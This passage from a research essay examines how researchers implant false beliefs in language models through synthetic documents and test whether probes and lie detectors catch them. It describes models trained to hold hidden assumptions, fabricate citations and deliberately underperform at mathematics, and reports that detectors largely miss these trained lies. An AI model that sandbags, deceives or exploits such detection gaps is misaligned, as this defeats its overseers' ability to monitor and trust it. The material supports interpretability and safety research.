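Researchers can also create a belief, which gives them evidence from the model's training as well as its behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama on these documents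 mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a system prompt designed to be as convincing as possible and with AlphaEdit, which alters specific weights to replace one stored association with another.

A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes would repeat it when asked but might not use it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. Some were practical, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others asked about a consequence, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, or asked for a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The trained and prompted models usually relied on the implanted claims in these tasks, but the models edited with AlphaEdit did not.

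When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, to the point of using only paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect tasks. The indirect tasks are more demanding because a model can learn to assert a claim without learning to reason from it.

A model's behavior can help interpret a failed transfer. If a probe doesn't detect the claim about cakes but the model sets the oven to 450°F, the model has the information and is using it. It is riskier to infer that a model doesn't believe a claim because it fails to act on it, since the model might believe the claim and still fail to connect it to a maintenance budget.

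The prompted models may have drawn these inferences only because they were going along with the prompt. The scores may also be slightly too high, because a language model judged whether each response fitted the true or the implanted claim, and Slocum and colleagues left out responses that it judged ambiguous.

### Surviving a challenge

Slocum and colleagues next challenged the claims. In one test, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed the model text that asserted the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

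Most of the claims implanted by training survived challenges from a second model. The trained models often tried to persuade it, citing supporting details from their training documents, while the prompted models often gave way. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that the prompts had not changed the models' underlying beliefs. But the models may have accepted the prompted claims and then had good reason to drop them, since the prompt was their only support and the models had learned that it was unreliable. A claim learned from 40,000 documents also has support in the weights, which the challenge does not change.

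To check whether the trained models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models don't behave like this, so they aren't pretending in the way an instructed model does. But the control can't rule out a more persistent pretence produced by training.

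The brittle claims were those that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One model used this law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The implanted law was available to the model for calculating and the real one for criticising, so a single verdict on what it believed would misdescribe it, as it would Elga and Rayo's witness.

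Models don't always believe the claims they defend or disbelieve the ones they give up. Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned model defended false statements of ordinary fact that a probe still classified as false, and the research on sycophancy showed that a model can give way without disbelieving its original claim. How much resistance to expect also depends on the kind of belief. A single email should be enough to change a belief about the day of a meeting, but people rarely abandon commitments that support a whole worldview under argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) focuses on these commitments.

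### Probe readings of implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues could compare these results with those of a truth probe trained on general knowledge. They checked how often the probe scored the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Apart from the most blatant falsehoods, it did so for most claims, whether the models had learned them from documents or from a prompt.

The result for prompts seems to conflict with the role-play experiments, in which a prompt barely moved the readings or left true answers ranked above false ones. The role-play prompts, though, described a character and left the model to work out which facts the character would reject. Slocum and colleagues used prompts that argued for the claim itself, and chose the most effective of 20 versions. A model may treat a well-supported statement in its prompt as information about the world, but treat a description of a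 flat-earther as information about a role to play.

Results from the prompted models also show that a probe can overstate belief. The probe readings looked like those for real knowledge, but the models often abandoned the claims when challenged.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects with nothing implanted. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59, labelled according to the facts, and tested it on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the most plausible claims, which included all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

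Slocum and colleagues warn that when the probe caught a claim, it may have detected a side effect of training rather than disbelief in the model. The artificial documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seems. The model could still believe a claim that carried such traces, just as a person can remember learning something from a sensational article and still believe it. Training on implanted truths should stop a probe from simply detecting artificial documents, though it wouldn't remove every such clue.

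In one setting, the model's answers called the claim about the law of gravity false, which is evidence of disbelief apart from the probe's result. But if a model keeps affirming a claim under every challenge and uses it in its work, a probe that labels the claim false is more likely to have detected where the claim came from than disbelief.

### Beliefs that appear in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal a belief that contradicts the answer. Cooney and colleagues used this reasoning to build the most direct test so far of whether lie detectors miss models' beliefs. They first surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, one model that was supposed to assume every user was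 a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some secretly assumed that the user was a woman, or a man. Others had a hidden habit, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately doing badly at mathematics when the question was in English. To make each model, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the original model's reasoning and answers, used another model to tidy them up, and trained the original model on the edited text without the system prompt. They discarded examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

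Because the models had been trained on this reasoning, they might have learned to write it without relying on it. Cooney and colleagues therefore set new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. In such tasks, the models based on the newer Qwen acted on the gender they had learned 78% of the time, and those based on the older Qwen did so 60% of the time. The models that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, even when the problem was disguised as an interview puzzle.

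The detectors had done well on prompted lies. In that test, 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters answered quiz questions under prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. Every detector tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The table compares the detectors on prompted lies and on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

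| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The third detector asks 50 unrelated questions after a possible lie and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, maintained a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

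Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, yet its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. A probe that caught 5% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The first probe had lost some of its signal, but hardly any of these lies scored high enough to reach its threshold.

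Mislabelled examples are a less likely cause of the low score. If some of the supposed lies were sincere, a perfect detector would classify them as honest, and its score would fall by half the fraction that were sincere. Mislabelling alone would lower the score to 0.65 only if 70% of the supposed lies were sincere, which is hard to reconcile with the models' reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks.

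Training seems to have made the lies harder for the follow-up-question probe to detect. This probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same secret about gender, so the subject doesn't explain its worse performance after training. A shift in the model's truth direction during training doesn't explain it either, because they trained a new probe for each model. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted version.

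Failing to detect a lie when a model denies something doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the belief. A model may take the user to be a woman and use this in a translation, but have learned to deny it so thoroughly that its activations don't mark the denial as a lie. A truth probe applied to the statement "The user is a woman" would test the belief more directly.

Written reasoning also has a more general limit as a check on probes. Smith and colleagues point out that labelling lies by what a model writes in its reasoning counts every lie it doesn't mention there as honest. A probe that had only learned to detect talk of deceiving someone would then look like a perfect lie detector. Probes would be most useful for catching the unmentioned lies, which this test leaves out.

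### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can add when a probe finds no belief | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Some other activation carries the information and affects behaviour | The push may work through word associations, or may miss the relevant layer |
| Inference from the claim | The model uses the claim where nobody mentions it | A model that is playing along may draw the same inferences |
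| Resistance to challenge | The claim doesn't rest on the prompt alone | Training can make a model stubborn, and a believer may have good reason to give way |
| Written reasoning | What the model takes into account just before a false answer | The model may have learned to write the reasoning, and some beliefs never appear in it |

When a belief might be bound to a context, the timing of the evidence matters as much as the kind. Written reasoning comes from the same reply as the false answer, but a translation task in a new conversation shows only that the model has the belief in that conversation. The model might still lack the belief when asked about it directly. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by setting the task in the same conversation, right after the denial.

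Two kinds of evidence are much stronger together if the same training couldn't have produced both directly. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on documents that contained no debates with a user. The models defended a claim in an argument and also used it to program an oven. They hadn't been trained directly on either behaviour, so belief is a simpler explanation for the two together.

Implanted claims could also reduce the circularity. Researchers could train a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, confirm the belief with indirect tasks and challenges, and then instruct the model to tell users 350°F. If it still set the oven to 450°F in the same conversation, they would have good evidence of a lie without reading its reasoning. Because the lie would be factually true, a probe that tracks the facts would score "350°F" as true, while one that tracks the model's beliefs would score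 it as false.
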